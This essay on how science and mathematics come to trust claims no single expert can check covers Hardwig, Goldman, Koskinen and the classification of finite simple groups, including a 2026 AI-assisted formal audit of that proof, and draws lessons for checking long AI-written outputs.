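# How science trusts claims no single expert can verify, and what this teaches about checking AI

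## What does it mean to accept a claim that no one person can check?

Scientists accept many results even though no single person has examined all the evidence for them. The proof of a theorem can fill thousands of pages, and an experiment can require dozens or hundreds of people with different training. Philosophers in social epistemology, the study of how people gain knowledge with one another's help, ask what such acceptance is based on. Much of the present debate goes back to the philosopher John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), whose main example is a physics paper with 99 authors.

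*Charm Photoproduction Cross Section at 20 GeV* (Abe, Bacon and colleagues, 1983), from the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center in California, reports how often high-energy photons produce charmed particles when they strike hydrogen. Charmed particles contain a heavy type of quark and decay almost at once. Physicists express this rate as a cross section, an effective target area, and the measured value was 63 nanobarns (a nanobarn is 10⁻³⁷ square metres). The article is three and a half pages long.

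William Bugg, one of the authors, told Hardwig that the experiment belonged to a series costing perhaps $10 million. Building the equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years, and some 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. The collaboration split into five geographic groups, looked through 2.5 million photographs, measured 300,000 events and isolated 47 that showed charm. One group spent about 60 person-years on roughly a third of the data. If the others worked at the same pace, all the work together took some 280 person-years.

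Even a very long-lived physicist could not have done it alone. All 99 authors were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the result required it. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have designed and built the apparatus. Bugg also expected someone to find a better technique within three years, so a physicist repeating the work alone would have finished with an obsolete result. Hardwig adds that many of the authors would not even know how a given number in their own article was calculated.

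The figure of 63 nanobarns illustrates why. To turn a count of events into a rate, the collaboration needed the number of photons in the beam, the share of charm events that set off the cameras, and the share that the people scanning the film had noticed. It then used a computer simulation to correct for decays that its selection rules had excluded. The simulation used decay probabilities from another physicist's 1981 article and particle lifetimes from the collaboration's own earlier work. The result also depended on which pairs of charmed particles the beam had produced, which could not be determined from the film. Four models of the production gave values from 47.9 to 93.2 nanobarns, and the published figure is a compromise between the extremes. Hardwig observes that most footnotes citing earlier work are appeals to authority. To check this one number fully, a reader would have to follow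 several such footnotes to other people's experiments.

### Depending on other people's knowledge

*Epistemic dependence* means relying on another person's knowledge for a belief whose evidence one does not hold oneself. Hardwig puts it in a formula: B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe that p. B's reasons are about A. They may show that A did the necessary work and is competent to do it, but on his view they add nothing to the case for p, which is no stronger after B hears of A's evidence than it was before. A chain of such appeals therefore has to end with somebody who holds the evidence. Some philosophers would count facts about an expert as evidence for what the expert asserts. Hardwig allows that the word "evidence" is open to dispute here, and falls back on a weaker point that is hard to deny: B's reasons depend on A's. (Whether B is rational to believe p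 on such grounds is a further question.)

Dependence of this kind usually works through *testimony*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* defines as the act of a speaker or writer reporting something to an audience. One analysis group in the charm experiment gave testimony when it sent its measurements to the other four, and a colleague who accepted the measurements on the group's authority acquired a testimony-based belief.

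Colleagues differ in how much of such a report they could judge for themselves. Wagenknecht (2014), in *Opaque and Translucent Epistemic Dependence in Collaborative Scientific Practice*, distinguishes two kinds of dependence, based on observing scientists at work. A scientist's dependence on a colleague is *opaque* when she lacks the expertise to do the colleague's share of the work or assess it in depth, and *translucent* when she has that expertise but relies on the colleague anyway, typically to save time. When a physicist in one of the five groups used another group's film measurements, her dependence was translucent, because she measured the same sort of film herself and could have asked to see the frames. Her dependence on the engineers who kept the accelerator running was opaque. Wagenknecht stresses that many real cases fall between the two. A scientist's position can also change,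 since one who works beside a specialist for some years learns to spot at least the cruder mistakes.

But expertise does not always remove opacity. Jebeile's *Collaborative practice, epistemic dependence and opacity* examines the Herschel Space Observatory, a telescope launched in 2009. Herschel used a star tracker, a device that works out where the telescope is pointing from the positions of known stars. In orbit, the pointing turned out to be inaccurate. The supplier, citing industrial property, refused to disclose the tracker's specifications, so the mission's scientists had to measure and reduce the error themselves over several campaigns. They may well have had the competence to understand the device, but they lacked access to its specifications.

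### Four reasons why a claim escapes a single checker

No one person could check the charm paper, for several reasons. It helps to consider them separately because a remedy for one can be useless against another.

The simplest reason no one person can check a claim is that there is too much to check. The standard example in mathematics is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof fills thousands of journal pages, and 2.5 million photographs pose much the same problem in physics. Any competent person could check any one piece, so the obvious remedy is to divide the work among many checkers and have some pieces done twice. Abe and colleagues scanned their film twice to find out how many charm events the scanners missed, and put their scanning efficiency at 95 per cent. The usual reasoning is that if the second pass finds nine tenths of the events found in the first,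 a single pass catches about nine tenths of all events. This assumes that the two passes miss events independently. If some events are hard for anyone to see, both passes miss them and the estimate comes out too high.

When a claim spans several fields, adding more readers from the same field does not help. Uygun Tunç (2022), in *We should redefine scientific expertise*, writes that specialists today normally have an incomplete understanding of both the phenomena they study and the tools and methods they use. Someone therefore has to connect the parts. Miller and Freiman, in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, report from studies of interdisciplinary groups that one person, usually a leader, takes charge of integrating the work, while members gradually learn and negotiate the assumptions of one another's fields. The astrophysicist Vera Könyves filled this role for Herschel. She knew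 enough about every speciality involved to anticipate what the users of the data would need from the programmers. But such people are scarce, and the others then depend on them.

Cost can also prevent replication, since many laboratories may have the skill to repeat an experiment but no reason to spend the money. Hardwig says scientists repeat one another's experiments only when the result is important and something about it seems fishy. They can instead examine the original run more closely. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, notes that the scientific community expects researchers to document their work so that other experts can check it later if needed. A team can also analyse its existing data a second way. Abe and colleagues recalculated the cross section by giving each decay its own statistical weight, and got consistent values. The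 second method needed fewer assumptions about how the particles arise, but it made the same assumption as the first about which types of charmed particle were present, so it could not have exposed a mistake in that assumption.

Finally, even a reader with unlimited money and the right training cannot check a computation that is opaque. Long chains of programs turned Herschel's raw signals into images, and the astronomers who used the images had mostly not written those programs. Reading them would have helped only partly. Jebeile argues that each step of a calculation may be intelligible, but a computer performs so many steps so fast that nobody can follow the whole run, and when a result looks wrong it is hard to tell which stage caused the error. The remedy is to test the output. Herschel's scientists found errors on the finished maps, corrected the programs and ran them again, and the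 products took two to four years to stabilise. Jebeile suggests that a process has proved robust once these exchanges between users and developers stop. That seems right if users can recognise a faulty map, but they would also have no complaints about an error that left the map looking plausible.

### The claim, the process and the source

The remedies above involve different kinds of checks. A checker can test the claim itself against evidence obtained in another way, or she can inspect whether each stage of the process that produced it was sound. If she can do neither, she can still check the reliability of the source, meaning the person or group that vouches for the claim.

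Physicists could do all of these with the charm result. Abe and colleagues tested the claim by plotting their value beside theoretical predictions and measurements from other laboratories. A later report from the same facility, *Charm photoproduction at 20 GeV including preliminary lifetime results*, used improved optics and put the cross section at 60 nanobarns. That is close to the earlier 63, but the later figure has uncertainties of 8 and 21 nanobarns, so the agreement does not rule out a fairly large mistake. Both results also came from the same apparatus, and a fault common to both runs would have shifted both numbers.

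The collaboration's checks on the process were more thorough. It scanned the film twice. It also took every fiftieth frame without waiting for the trigger that normally fired the cameras, so that it could estimate how many charm events the trigger had missed (about 8 per cent). Checks like these can show where a fault is as well as that one exists. They require access and at least some of the relevant expertise, so they suit translucent dependence far better than opaque dependence.

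Someone in an opaque position has to rely largely on the source. In the field studies that Miller and Freiman review, scientists question collaborators about their work and judge how well the answers hold up. They also consider affiliation and publication record, though nobody knows quite how closely these signs of standing correspond to reliability.

The Dutch social psychologist Diederik Stapel had awards, research funding and a high reputation. He designed experiments in full detail, but invented the data instead of running them. Uygun Tunç counts 59 retracted papers by Stapel and points out that his results aroused no suspicion because they matched the predictions of his field's leading theories. The source looked excellent and the claims looked plausible, but a check on the process could have started by asking whether the experiments had taken place.

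### When one step needs two specialisms

Hardwig sketches how knowledge builds up in a team of five. A and B each establish a fact. C takes A's fact on trust and draws an inference from it. D takes B's fact and C's conclusion on trust and combines them into a final result. E accepts that result from D. Nobody holds all the evidence, but each inference is made by one person who can judge it.

That last condition can fail. A *cross-domain step* is a step in an argument that depends on two specialisms, so that an expert in only one cannot check it. Planning Herschel's observations involved such steps. Somebody had to translate what physicists expected to see into instructions for a computer, and Jebeile notes that this took knowledge of both physics and computer science.

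The same difficulty arises with a *long multi-domain output*, which here means an AI-written report, plan, proof or analysis that draws on several specialisms and is too long for one reader to check. Suppose an AI system writes a 300-page plan for changing the disinfectant in a city's drinking water. A chemist confirms the forecast of how much lead the old pipes will release on average. A toxicologist confirms the level at which steady exposure harms a child. The plan then concludes that children will be safe because the average is below that level. But pipes can occasionally shed flakes of lead, and a child may swallow a large dose in a single glass. To spot the error, a reader has to know both how pipes shed lead and what a short, heavy dose does to a child. Each expert may therefore approve a page that is correct on its own and miss the error in the conclusion.

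AI researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods that let people supervise AI work they could not evaluate unaided. In one method, a second AI system criticises the first one's output so that a human judge can concentrate on the points in dispute.

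## When is it reasonable to rely on specialists you cannot check?

In the five-person team that Hardwig describes, D draws the final conclusion from other people's work and E accepts it on D's word. Hardwig leaves his readers to choose between two accounts of who knows that the conclusion is true. Perhaps D and E know it vicariously, without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding what they know, which conflicts with the old idea that a knower must have the evidence. Or perhaps only the five together know it, so that each member may say "we know" but not "I know". This keeps the old idea but makes the knower a group rather than a person. One could also deny that such results are knowledge, but this would disqualify a great deal of science.

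According to Hardwig, a layperson may raise objections but must let the expert judge whether they are any good. She may refuse to defer only for reasons that concern the expert personally, for example because he has a stake in the outcome or is covering for colleagues. If the best experts disagree, she should suspend judgement or admit that she is choosing on a basis other than reason.

Several philosophers reply that laypeople are better placed than this suggests. In *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Almassi rejects the thesis that laypeople have no evidence. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) argues that a person who lacks an expert's reasons can still have her own reasons for thinking that one expert's case is better than a rival's.

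Miller, in *Why (Some) Knowledge Is the Property of a Community*, thinks such replies miss the point, because having some evidence is not the same as having enough for knowledge. His example is the solar eclipse of 1919, after which the astronomer Arthur Eddington announced that observations had confirmed Einstein's general relativity. Miller follows two historians who hold that Eddington discarded eighteen photographic plates without a scientific reason, and that the plates favoured Newton. A reader called Hyde sees the headline in our world and believes the theory. In an imagined world where the team did everything properly, a reader called Jekyll sees the same headline and forms the same true belief. Miller says that Jekyll knows and Hyde does not. The two men hold identical evidence, so the difference must lie in the evidence that other people hold, and Miller therefore takes the communal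 side of the dilemma. (Another historian, Daniel Kennefick, argues that there was a good reason to drop the plates. Miller is unconvinced, and says his argument needs only that cases like Hyde's are fairly common.)

Miller may well be right about knowledge, but a newspaper reader also has to decide what to act on, and that depends on how often such headlines are sound. If nineteen in twenty are, both men are reasonable to rely on this one, and Hyde is unlucky. The eclipse case still shows that evidence about an expert is informative to the extent that it would probably have looked different if the expert had been wrong. The headline would have been the same whether or not the experiment had worked, so it could not help a reader tell the two situations apart.

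### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman imagines a novice who must choose between two experts who disagree and has no opinions of her own to test them against. She might consider the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

A layperson cannot tell whether most of the premises in experts' arguments are true, but she can follow the exchange. If one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves objections unanswered, that is some sign of the first expert's greater expertise. This only works if she sees both sides argue in full, not just a short press summary. Speed and fluency are poor signs, since a coached witness has both. Clark, in *How Can We Assess Whether to Trust Collectives of Scientists?*, adds that judging by debate favours smooth talkers and disadvantages people with accents.

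Third-party appraisals include degrees and professional licences. A credential shows a novice that established experts think the holder has mastered what those experts consider fundamental. This is useful if the established experts are competent. Goldman cites work by the psychologist Robyn Dawes that casts doubt on the expertise of mental health professionals, despite their many credentials.

An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for an outsider to find out. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of those with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those that drug companies funded. Companies may partly have chosen to fund studies of their more promising drugs, so we cannot infer from the gap how many conclusions were wrong. Still, if one expert has a stake and another has none, a novice has a reason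 to prefer the second. Comparing interests does not help her when a whole field shares a bias, for instance because everyone in it exaggerates the strength of their results to attract funding.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. He argues that a novice can check some of an expert's answers without understanding the subject, because a question can be out of her reach now and within it later. Few people today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a person who knows nothing about air conditioners can tell whether a repaired one works. Experts who have proved themselves in this way can vouch for the people they train.

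At the frontier of research there are few such moments. Miller points out that people can also succeed for the wrong reasons. Until the nineteenth century, for example, craftsmen made excellent steel by combining sound technique with magical exorcism. A good record can also make other people less vigilant, as Miller thinks Eddington's did. Wilholt (2015), in *Collaborative Research, Scientific Communities, and the Social Diffusion of Trustworthiness*, adds that many research groups exist for a single study and so have no record. The members' own records are only a partial substitute, because a group's reliability also depends on how it shares and processes information. A track record is therefore most informative when someone answers many similar questions and everyone can soon see the outcomes.

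### When does agreement add anything?

Suppose an engineer says that a dam's foundation will hold. She is right 80 per cent of the time, both for foundations that will hold and for those that won't, and before hearing her you thought the chances were even. She is four times as likely to say this if the foundation will hold (0.8) as if it won't (0.2), so the odds that it will hold are now 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent.

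A second engineer, who is also right 80 per cent of the time, says "yes" too. How much this adds depends on how likely he was to agree with her in each case:

odds after both = odds after the first × (chance that he agrees if she is right ÷ chance that he agrees if she is wrong)

| How the second engineer reached his view | Agrees if she is right | Agrees if she is wrong | Odds after both | Probability that the foundation is sound |
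|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made his own survey, with errors unrelated to hers | 80% | 20% | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Made his own survey, but shares some of her blind spots | 90% | 60% | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Repeats whatever she says | 100% | 100% | 4 to 1 | 80% |

Goldman's general rule is that another opinion adds weight only if its holder is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Counting opinions can therefore mislead badly. Suppose the first engineer has five followers who repeat her "yes", and two engineers with independent surveys say "no". The six together contribute odds of 4 to 1 for "yes" and the two contribute 16 to 1 for "no", so the combined odds favor "no" by 4 to 1.

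*Correlated errors* are mistakes that several checkers tend to make on the same items. They occur among AI models as well as among people with the same training. A novice can find out how independent two experts are by asking how each came to the view. It is good evidence of independence if they ran separate experiments, or if the second expert went through the first one's reasons, looked for objections the first had not considered, and found that those objections failed.

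Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. Followers do seem to count in at least one situation. In the table, we already know that the first engineer is right 80 per cent of the time. If you had no idea how good she was, five sensible people choosing to follow her might be some evidence that she was reliable, provided they had a good way of choosing.

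### Which errors does a field prefer to risk?

Even a competent and honest expert has to decide which mistakes to guard against. Wilholt imagines giving a rapid HIV test to all 80 million people in Germany, of whom about 40,000 carry the virus. The test detects every carrier but also gives false positives to 0.3 per cent of everyone else, which is 239,880 people. A sham test that always came out negative would be useless, yet it would make only 40,000 mistakes and so have a higher share of correct results (99.95 per cent against 99.70).

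Wilholt concludes that no single figure for reliability can rank methods. One has to consider how reliable a method's positive results are, how reliable its negative results are, and how often it gives a definite result for a given effort, which he calls its power. Improving one of these usually makes another worse. The right balance depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, which is a value judgement.

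Scientists mostly follow their field's conventions in making this judgement, rather than making it afresh for each study. One familiar convention is to call a result statistically significant only if chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme no more than 5 per cent of the time. Wilholt also discusses a proposal to require every safety experiment on genetically modified crops to start from a causal hypothesis. This rule would stop researchers from mistaking some chance correlations for harm, but they would also miss real harms that nobody had thought of. Shared conventions let a scientist use a colleague's result without guessing at the colleague's values. So anyone who trusts the result is also trusting the field to have struck a suitable balance between false alarms and missed effects.

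*The Limits of Conventional Justification* adds that such conventions should be accepted only provisionally and must stay open to empirical criticism. Otherwise, an industry that benefits from an outdated standard could help keep it in place.

These conventions can cause trouble when work passes from one field to another. Suppose ecologists report finding no effect of a chemical on fish, using a standard that tolerates many missed effects. An engineer who treats the report as proof of safety has made a mistake, even though the ecologists followed the rules of their field. Wilholt does allow that an outsider who disagrees with a field's balance can still rely on its results, more cautiously, if the balance is predictable. To do this, the engineer would have to know what balance the ecologists had used.

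### Fields where only experts can recognise experts

Non-experts can check astronomers by seeing whether the eclipses they predict occur. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field a *cognitive island* if it has no test of expertise that non-experts could use and no link to another field that has one. Morality and aesthetics are plausible candidates.

The condition about links matters a good deal. Nobody alive will see whether a nuclear waste store stays sealed for ten thousand years. But the geologists who forecast that it will stay sealed also make predictions about groundwater that come true or fail within a few years. Those predictions link their field to results people can check, though success over five years is limited evidence about ten thousand.

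Nguyen thinks expert advice on an island can still be of some use, but he warns of what he calls a runaway echo chamber. Someone with poor judgement picks advisers who share her faults, their advice makes her judgement worse, and she then uses that worse judgement to pick more advisers. Outside an island, a failed prediction could break the cycle.

### Does science need people who can answer for their work?

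To rely on something is to count on it to work. Many philosophers use "trust" to mean relying on someone and also holding them answerable if they fail. A climber relies on her rope and is disappointed if it snaps, but she is betrayed if her partner lied about inspecting it.

Koskinen describes a widely held position she calls the necessary trust view. A scientist whose dependence on a colleague is opaque cannot repeat his work, so she needs him to be honest as well as skilled, and to make acceptable decisions about which errors to risk. Peer review and other checks reduce her exposure, but she also has to trust the people who carry them out. On this view, only someone who can take responsibility can properly be trusted, which is one reason it matters who signs a paper as an author. Scientists can use an instrument they do not understand because they trust its designers, who understand it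 and can answer for it.

Many AI systems do not fit this arrangement. Even the people who built them cannot follow how they reach a result, so nobody can take full, informed responsibility for how they work. Koskinen concludes that the theory has a gap, because scientists now depend on AI systems without being able to see how they work, as they once depended only on people, but the systems are not agents that could deserve trust.

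Koskinen considers whether a scientist and her AI system might count as a single agent, with the scientist answering for both. The scientist, however, could answer only for mistakes she could notice. She would see at once that an image classifier had labelled a seagull as a toaster, but she might never spot a subtler error. Koskinen accepts one use of opaque AI without reservation. If a system only suggests a hypothesis, and people then justify it by other means, its opacity does no harm.

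Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, disputes the premise that collaboration needs trust. In his terms, trusting a scientist means acting on the assumption that she has good reasons for what she reports, while relying on her means assuming only that she can have good reasons and tries to. A baseball manager puts a batter in the team without assuming that he will hit the ball, since even the best hitters miss more often than they hit. A lost hiker follows directions from a stranger who is not quite sure of them, and asks again when she meets someone else. Machery argues that scientists could rely on one another in the same way, and would be justified if they chose their collaborators by genuine signs of competence and intention. They could then carry on working even if trust turned out to be unjustified.

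This seems right for a single report that somebody can follow up, but it is harder to apply to a long chain of work. If a conclusion depends on ten contributions, each with a 95 per cent chance of being sound, and errors occur independently, all ten are sound only about 60 per cent of the time. The hiker can ask a second person when she has doubts, but a scientist who cannot check a contribution may have no one else to ask. Machery's proposal also leaves Koskinen's gap open, because the kind of reliance he describes still assumes that the other party tries to have good reasons, and it is unclear what that would mean for an image classifier.

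### Can a measured record replace accountability?

A different response is to measure how well the system works instead of requiring an agent who can answer for it. Koskinen discusses a version by the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, who hold that scientists may rely on an opaque simulation if they can show that it consistently gives reliable results. The evidence can come from tests of its output, checks that the results hold when the assumptions change, its past successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

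Koskinen agrees that this describes what scientists do. But she objects that Durán and Formanek do not separate trust from reliance or discuss responsibility, so their account is incompatible with the necessary trust view. That objection is weak for anyone willing to give up that view. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and patients were not unreasonable to take it.

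More seriously, a record covers only the conditions under which somebody compiled it. Koskinen describes an experiment in which researchers designed a small printed patch that made image classifiers report a toaster, almost regardless of what else was in the picture. A classifier's excellent score on ordinary photographs would not have revealed this weakness. People also have to choose the tests, report the failures and decide which errors are tolerable, so anyone who relies on a measured record still needs the testers to be accountable. A hospital can name someone who is accountable for the decision to use a diagnostic system, even if nobody can explain each of its diagnoses.

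This arrangement suits a system that answers thousands of similar questions when the outcomes are soon known. A 300-page plan for a city's drinking water is a one-off, and any harm might take years to appear. Even if earlier plans had good results, the city would learn rather little from them about the one step in this plan where the chemistry and the toxicology have to fit together.

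## How did mathematicians come to accept a proof that nobody had read in full?

The classification of finite simple groups was also a one-off, and mathematicians relied on it for some 45 years before anyone had checked the whole proof. About 100 people wrote the proof in roughly 500 articles, totaling 10,000 to 15,000 journal pages. In October 2026 the company Axiom released the first complete version that a computer had checked. We can therefore compare what the experts believed about their proof with what was wrong with it.

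A group is a collection of transformations in which doing any two in turn gives a third, and each has an inverse. A cube, for instance, has 24 rotations that leave it looking the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups, which do not break down any further, much as whole numbers break down into primes. According to the theorem, every finite simple group is one of the following:

- a cyclic group of prime order, such as the rotations of a regular polygon with a prime number of sides;
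- an alternating group, which consists of the rearrangements of five or more objects that an even number of swaps can produce;
- a member of one of 16 infinite families "of Lie type", built over finite number systems;
- one of 26 sporadic groups that fit into no family. The largest, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

The hard part is proving that the list of finite simple groups is complete, as group theorists claim to have done. By contrast, nobody tries to prove that chemists have found every possible element, as Ronald Solomon, one of the main contributors to the proof, says in *Rewriting the enormous theorem* (Thomas, 2015).

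### Dividing the work

In the proof, mathematicians suppose that the list is incomplete and consider the smallest simple group missing from it. They know a good deal about what this group can contain, because all smaller simple groups are on the list. They then show, case by case, that the group must be one of the known ones, which is a contradiction.

In 1963, Walter Feit and John Thompson published a 255-page proof that every non-cyclic finite simple group has an even number of elements. Such a group must contain an *involution*, an element that cancels itself when applied twice, like a half-turn. Richard Brauer and Kenneth Fowler had already proved that only finitely many simple groups can contain an involution with a given *centralizer*, the set of all elements that commute with that involution. A mathematician could therefore take one kind of centralizer and work out which simple groups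 it allowed.

Nobody had a plan for the whole problem until Daniel Gorenstein presented one in Chicago in June 1972. As Remmert and Waldecker describe in *Big mathematics*, he divided the problem into cases, pointed out which ones existing papers covered, and said where he expected trouble. Colleagues thought the plan was good but completely unrealistic, but it allowed a newcomer to work on one case without mastering the rest. Gorenstein assigned tasks and kept track of progress.

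Reviewers could not always follow the resulting papers. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell's *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration* cites Paul Fong's review of a 260-page article, in which Fong admitted that he had not read or followed all the details. Gorenstein made a similar admission about a 1969 paper by John Walter. When an interviewer asked him about it in 1981, he replied, "I said I couldn't. Neither could the referee."

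Habgood-Coote and Tanswell call these reviewers' dependence on the authors opaque, because in practice the reviewers could not validate the results themselves. One would expect it to be translucent, since they worked in the same field as the authors. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell draw on a 2012 study of the classification by the historian Alma Steingart, who found that the community relied instead on personal trust, familiarity and reputation.

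### Why they thought the proof was finished

By 1976 one contributor, Jon Alperin, had written to Feit that the game was over. Conferences in 1978 and 1979 strengthened the agreement. In a 1982 book, Gorenstein wrote that the proof was completed in February 1981, though he had given the date as August 1980 in an earlier draft. Many of the results were still unpublished at the time.

Group theorists knew that the papers contained mistakes. They distinguished "local" errors, which an expert could fix with known techniques, from errors that would threaten the result. In 1983 Feit described the prevailing view that any errors would be minor oversights or local ones, and that none would lead to new simple groups. Gorenstein justified this confidence by arguing that so many people had worked on simple groups, from such different perspectives, that every important configuration must have come up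 several times, and somebody would have noticed a missing group.

You can know that two large countries are not at war because you would have heard about it. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell, following the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, point out that this inference works only if a reliable source is looking into the matter, has had time to find out, and would tell you. Group theorists met these conditions only in part, because mathematicians do not systematically publish the errors they find in papers and will often just write to the author. An insider who heard the field's gossip could therefore learn something from hearing of no errors, but a number theorist who only wanted to cite the theorem could learn little.

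The announcement was premature. One of Gorenstein's cases, called *quasithin*, covers groups G for which a number e(G) is 2. This number is the largest count of independent, mutually commuting elements of the same odd prime order inside certain subgroups tied to the prime 2. Mathematicians had treated the quasithin case only partly, in unpublished work, and specialists came to realise that closing the gap would take deep and difficult mathematics. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed it in 2004, in two volumes totalling 1,221 pages.

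Gorenstein was therefore right that somebody would notice a serious problem, but for over twenty years many outsiders cited the theorem as proved when it was not. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell conclude that group theorists in 1980 may have been justified in believing there were no serious errors, but could not have known it. There was also some private doubt about how good the search had been. Solomon recalled a colleague asking Thompson to imagine arriving in heaven and learning that the list was one group short. Thompson said there was no chance he would ever find the missing group.

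### Knowledge that was not in the papers

Steingart emphasises that much of the classification passed between people face to face. Contributors met at long programmes and conferences, exchanged graduate students and circulated preprints within a fairly closed circle. They also used "well-known" theorems that nobody had written down, so a reader with all 500 articles would have lacked some of what she needed to check them.

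Such knowledge can die out. Steingart borrows the term "uninvention" from research on whether the ability to build nuclear weapons could disappear along with the people who had practised it. For the classification, the risk was that later mathematicians would have the papers but no longer understand how they fitted together or how to repair their errors. Smith said in 2015, "We could die, or we could retire, or we could forget."

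This was one reason for writing a second-generation proof. Gorenstein and Richard Lyons began it in the 1980s, and Solomon soon joined them. They wanted to correct local errors, use later ideas and put the whole argument in roughly one place. In 1994 they expected 3,000 to 4,000 pages. When Solomon spoke to Thomas in 2015, the estimate was 6,000 to 7,000. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell raise the possibility that the work was slow because the original contained serious errors that the team had to fix as they went.

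### Is it still a proof if only a community can check it?

Philosophers have proposed several properties that a proof should have, and the classification doesn't clearly have any of them. A proof has *surveyability* if one person can check it as a whole. Thomas Tymoczko proposed this requirement in 1979, soon after a computer checked a huge number of cases in the proof of the four-colour theorem. Kenny Easwaran proposed two others. A proof has *transferability* if a relevant expert would be convinced just by considering its steps, without taking the author's word for anything. It has *convertibility* if someone who found a counterexample to the theorem could trace it through the proof to the step that failed.

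A mistake by Thompson illustrates convertibility. He published his classification of one important type of simple group in six parts. The last, *Nonsolvable finite groups all of whose local subgroups are solvable, VI* (Thompson, 1974), reported that he had missed a group. He traced the omission to a particular case in the earlier work, redid that case, and added the group to the list in his main theorem, but nothing else had to change.

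No individual could do this for the whole classification. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell think we must therefore drop these requirements, deny that anyone has proved the theorem, or apply the requirements to communities. They favour the last option. A community can survey the whole proof if different members survey different papers and others survey how the papers connect. It could also trace a counterexample to its source, even if no member could do so alone. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell add a fourth property, *fixability*. A proof is fixable if experts could easily correct all its errors without substantial new mathematics.

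On this basis, they argue that the theorem's standing necessarily depends on the mathematical community. Anyone who believes the theorem is relying on that community to repair the proof's small errors and to have noticed any large ones. If anyone understands the proof in detail, it is the group theorists collectively.

A sceptic can object that "local error" has no clear boundary, so the community could call any mistake local once somebody had fixed it. Surveying a proof in pieces can also miss problems, because two papers can each be correct and still not fit together. In a separate project, a team based mainly at Tsinghua University used AI to formalize four early theorems of the classification. 韩 (2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that the team had to resolve a conflict between the definitions in two classic sources, which someone who read only one of them could not have spotted.

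### The 2026 audit

Axiom took 24 days to translate the classification into Lean, a proof assistant, which is software that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how its mathematicians and engineers directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of code. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the project followed the first-generation proof. This makes it useful as an audit, because a new proof by another route would have confirmed the theorem but revealed little about the old papers.

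The theorem held, and there is no 27th sporadic group. Most of the problems that the translation exposed were typographical errors, mistakes in tables or missing assumptions. But Axiom also counted 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record that it had to resolve. (People must still judge whether the formal statement matches the theorem group theorists have in mind, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends further tests for any AI-written Lean code.)

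One of the deviations was in the work that had closed the quasithin gap. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) reports in *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* that Aschbacher and Smith had claimed in a lemma that two quantities were equal. The agents found a group for which one quantity was 1 when the equation required 2. Replacing the equation with an inequality fixed the lemma, but later steps had used the equation, so the team had to extend an earlier argument to cover the affected cases.

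The most serious problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, gives the definition. Let O(G) be the largest normal subgroup of G with an odd number of elements ("normal" means, roughly, that it looks the same from everywhere in G). Let C(t) be the centralizer of an involution t. Then

G is unbalanced if, for some involution t, O(C(t)) is not contained in O(G).

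In a non-cyclic simple group, O(G) contains only the identity, so the group is unbalanced if the centralizer of one of its involutions has a normal subgroup of odd size with more than one element. These subgroups make it harder to identify a group from its centralizers, and the theorem states which groups can have them.

The project had started from a proof that Walter published in 1986. He wrongly assumed that a particular operation on the groups in a certain family would produce only simple groups from the same family. The mistake is like assuming that adding two odd numbers gives another odd number.

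The agents found a counterexample in PSL₂(49), a group of two-by-two matrices whose entries come from a number system with 49 elements. Raising every entry to the seventh power defines a symmetry of this group, and doing it twice restores every matrix, so the symmetry is an involution. It leaves exactly seven of the 49 numbers unchanged, so the matrices that commute with it include the smaller group PSL₂(7), which is not in Walter's family.

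The theorem was still true, but the project needed another way to prove it. Axiom consulted Lyons and Solomon, and a theory that Solomon developed in 1976 suggested a route. The agents then proved a new result, "Preservation of simple tops", and combined it with existing ones to prove the theorem. After the project was complete, Axiom's mathematicians found a shorter argument that used first-generation methods and did not need the new result.

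Walter's error at first seemed not to be local, since the repair required new mathematics, but the shorter argument suggests that the old techniques would have sufficed. Whether or not the error was local, Steingart's worry about knowledge dying out was reasonable, because Axiom sought help from two people who had been working on the classification for decades, one of whom had supplied the key idea fifty years earlier.

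Walter's colleagues knew that his papers needed careful reading. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell, writing before the audit, describe him as notorious for local errors, and Gorenstein had been unable to follow one of his earlier proofs. This informal knowledge gave mathematicians a reason to check his work, but nobody found this particular mistake for forty years.

The audit also weakens the argument that the theorem's standing must always depend on the mathematical community. A person can now accept the classification without relying on group theorists to have caught every error, because a computer has checked the steps. But finding and repairing the proof was a social process, and a reader who wants to understand it still needs the community.

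### Why did the theorem survive?

Suppose each of 500 papers has a 1 per cent chance of containing a flaw, and that flaws occur independently. The chance that all of them are sound is

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0066, or about 0.7 per cent.

On average, five papers would be flawed. We could be 95 per cent sure that none was flawed only if the chance of a flaw in each were about 1 in 10,000. That seems far beyond what refereeing can achieve when the referee has not followed the argument.

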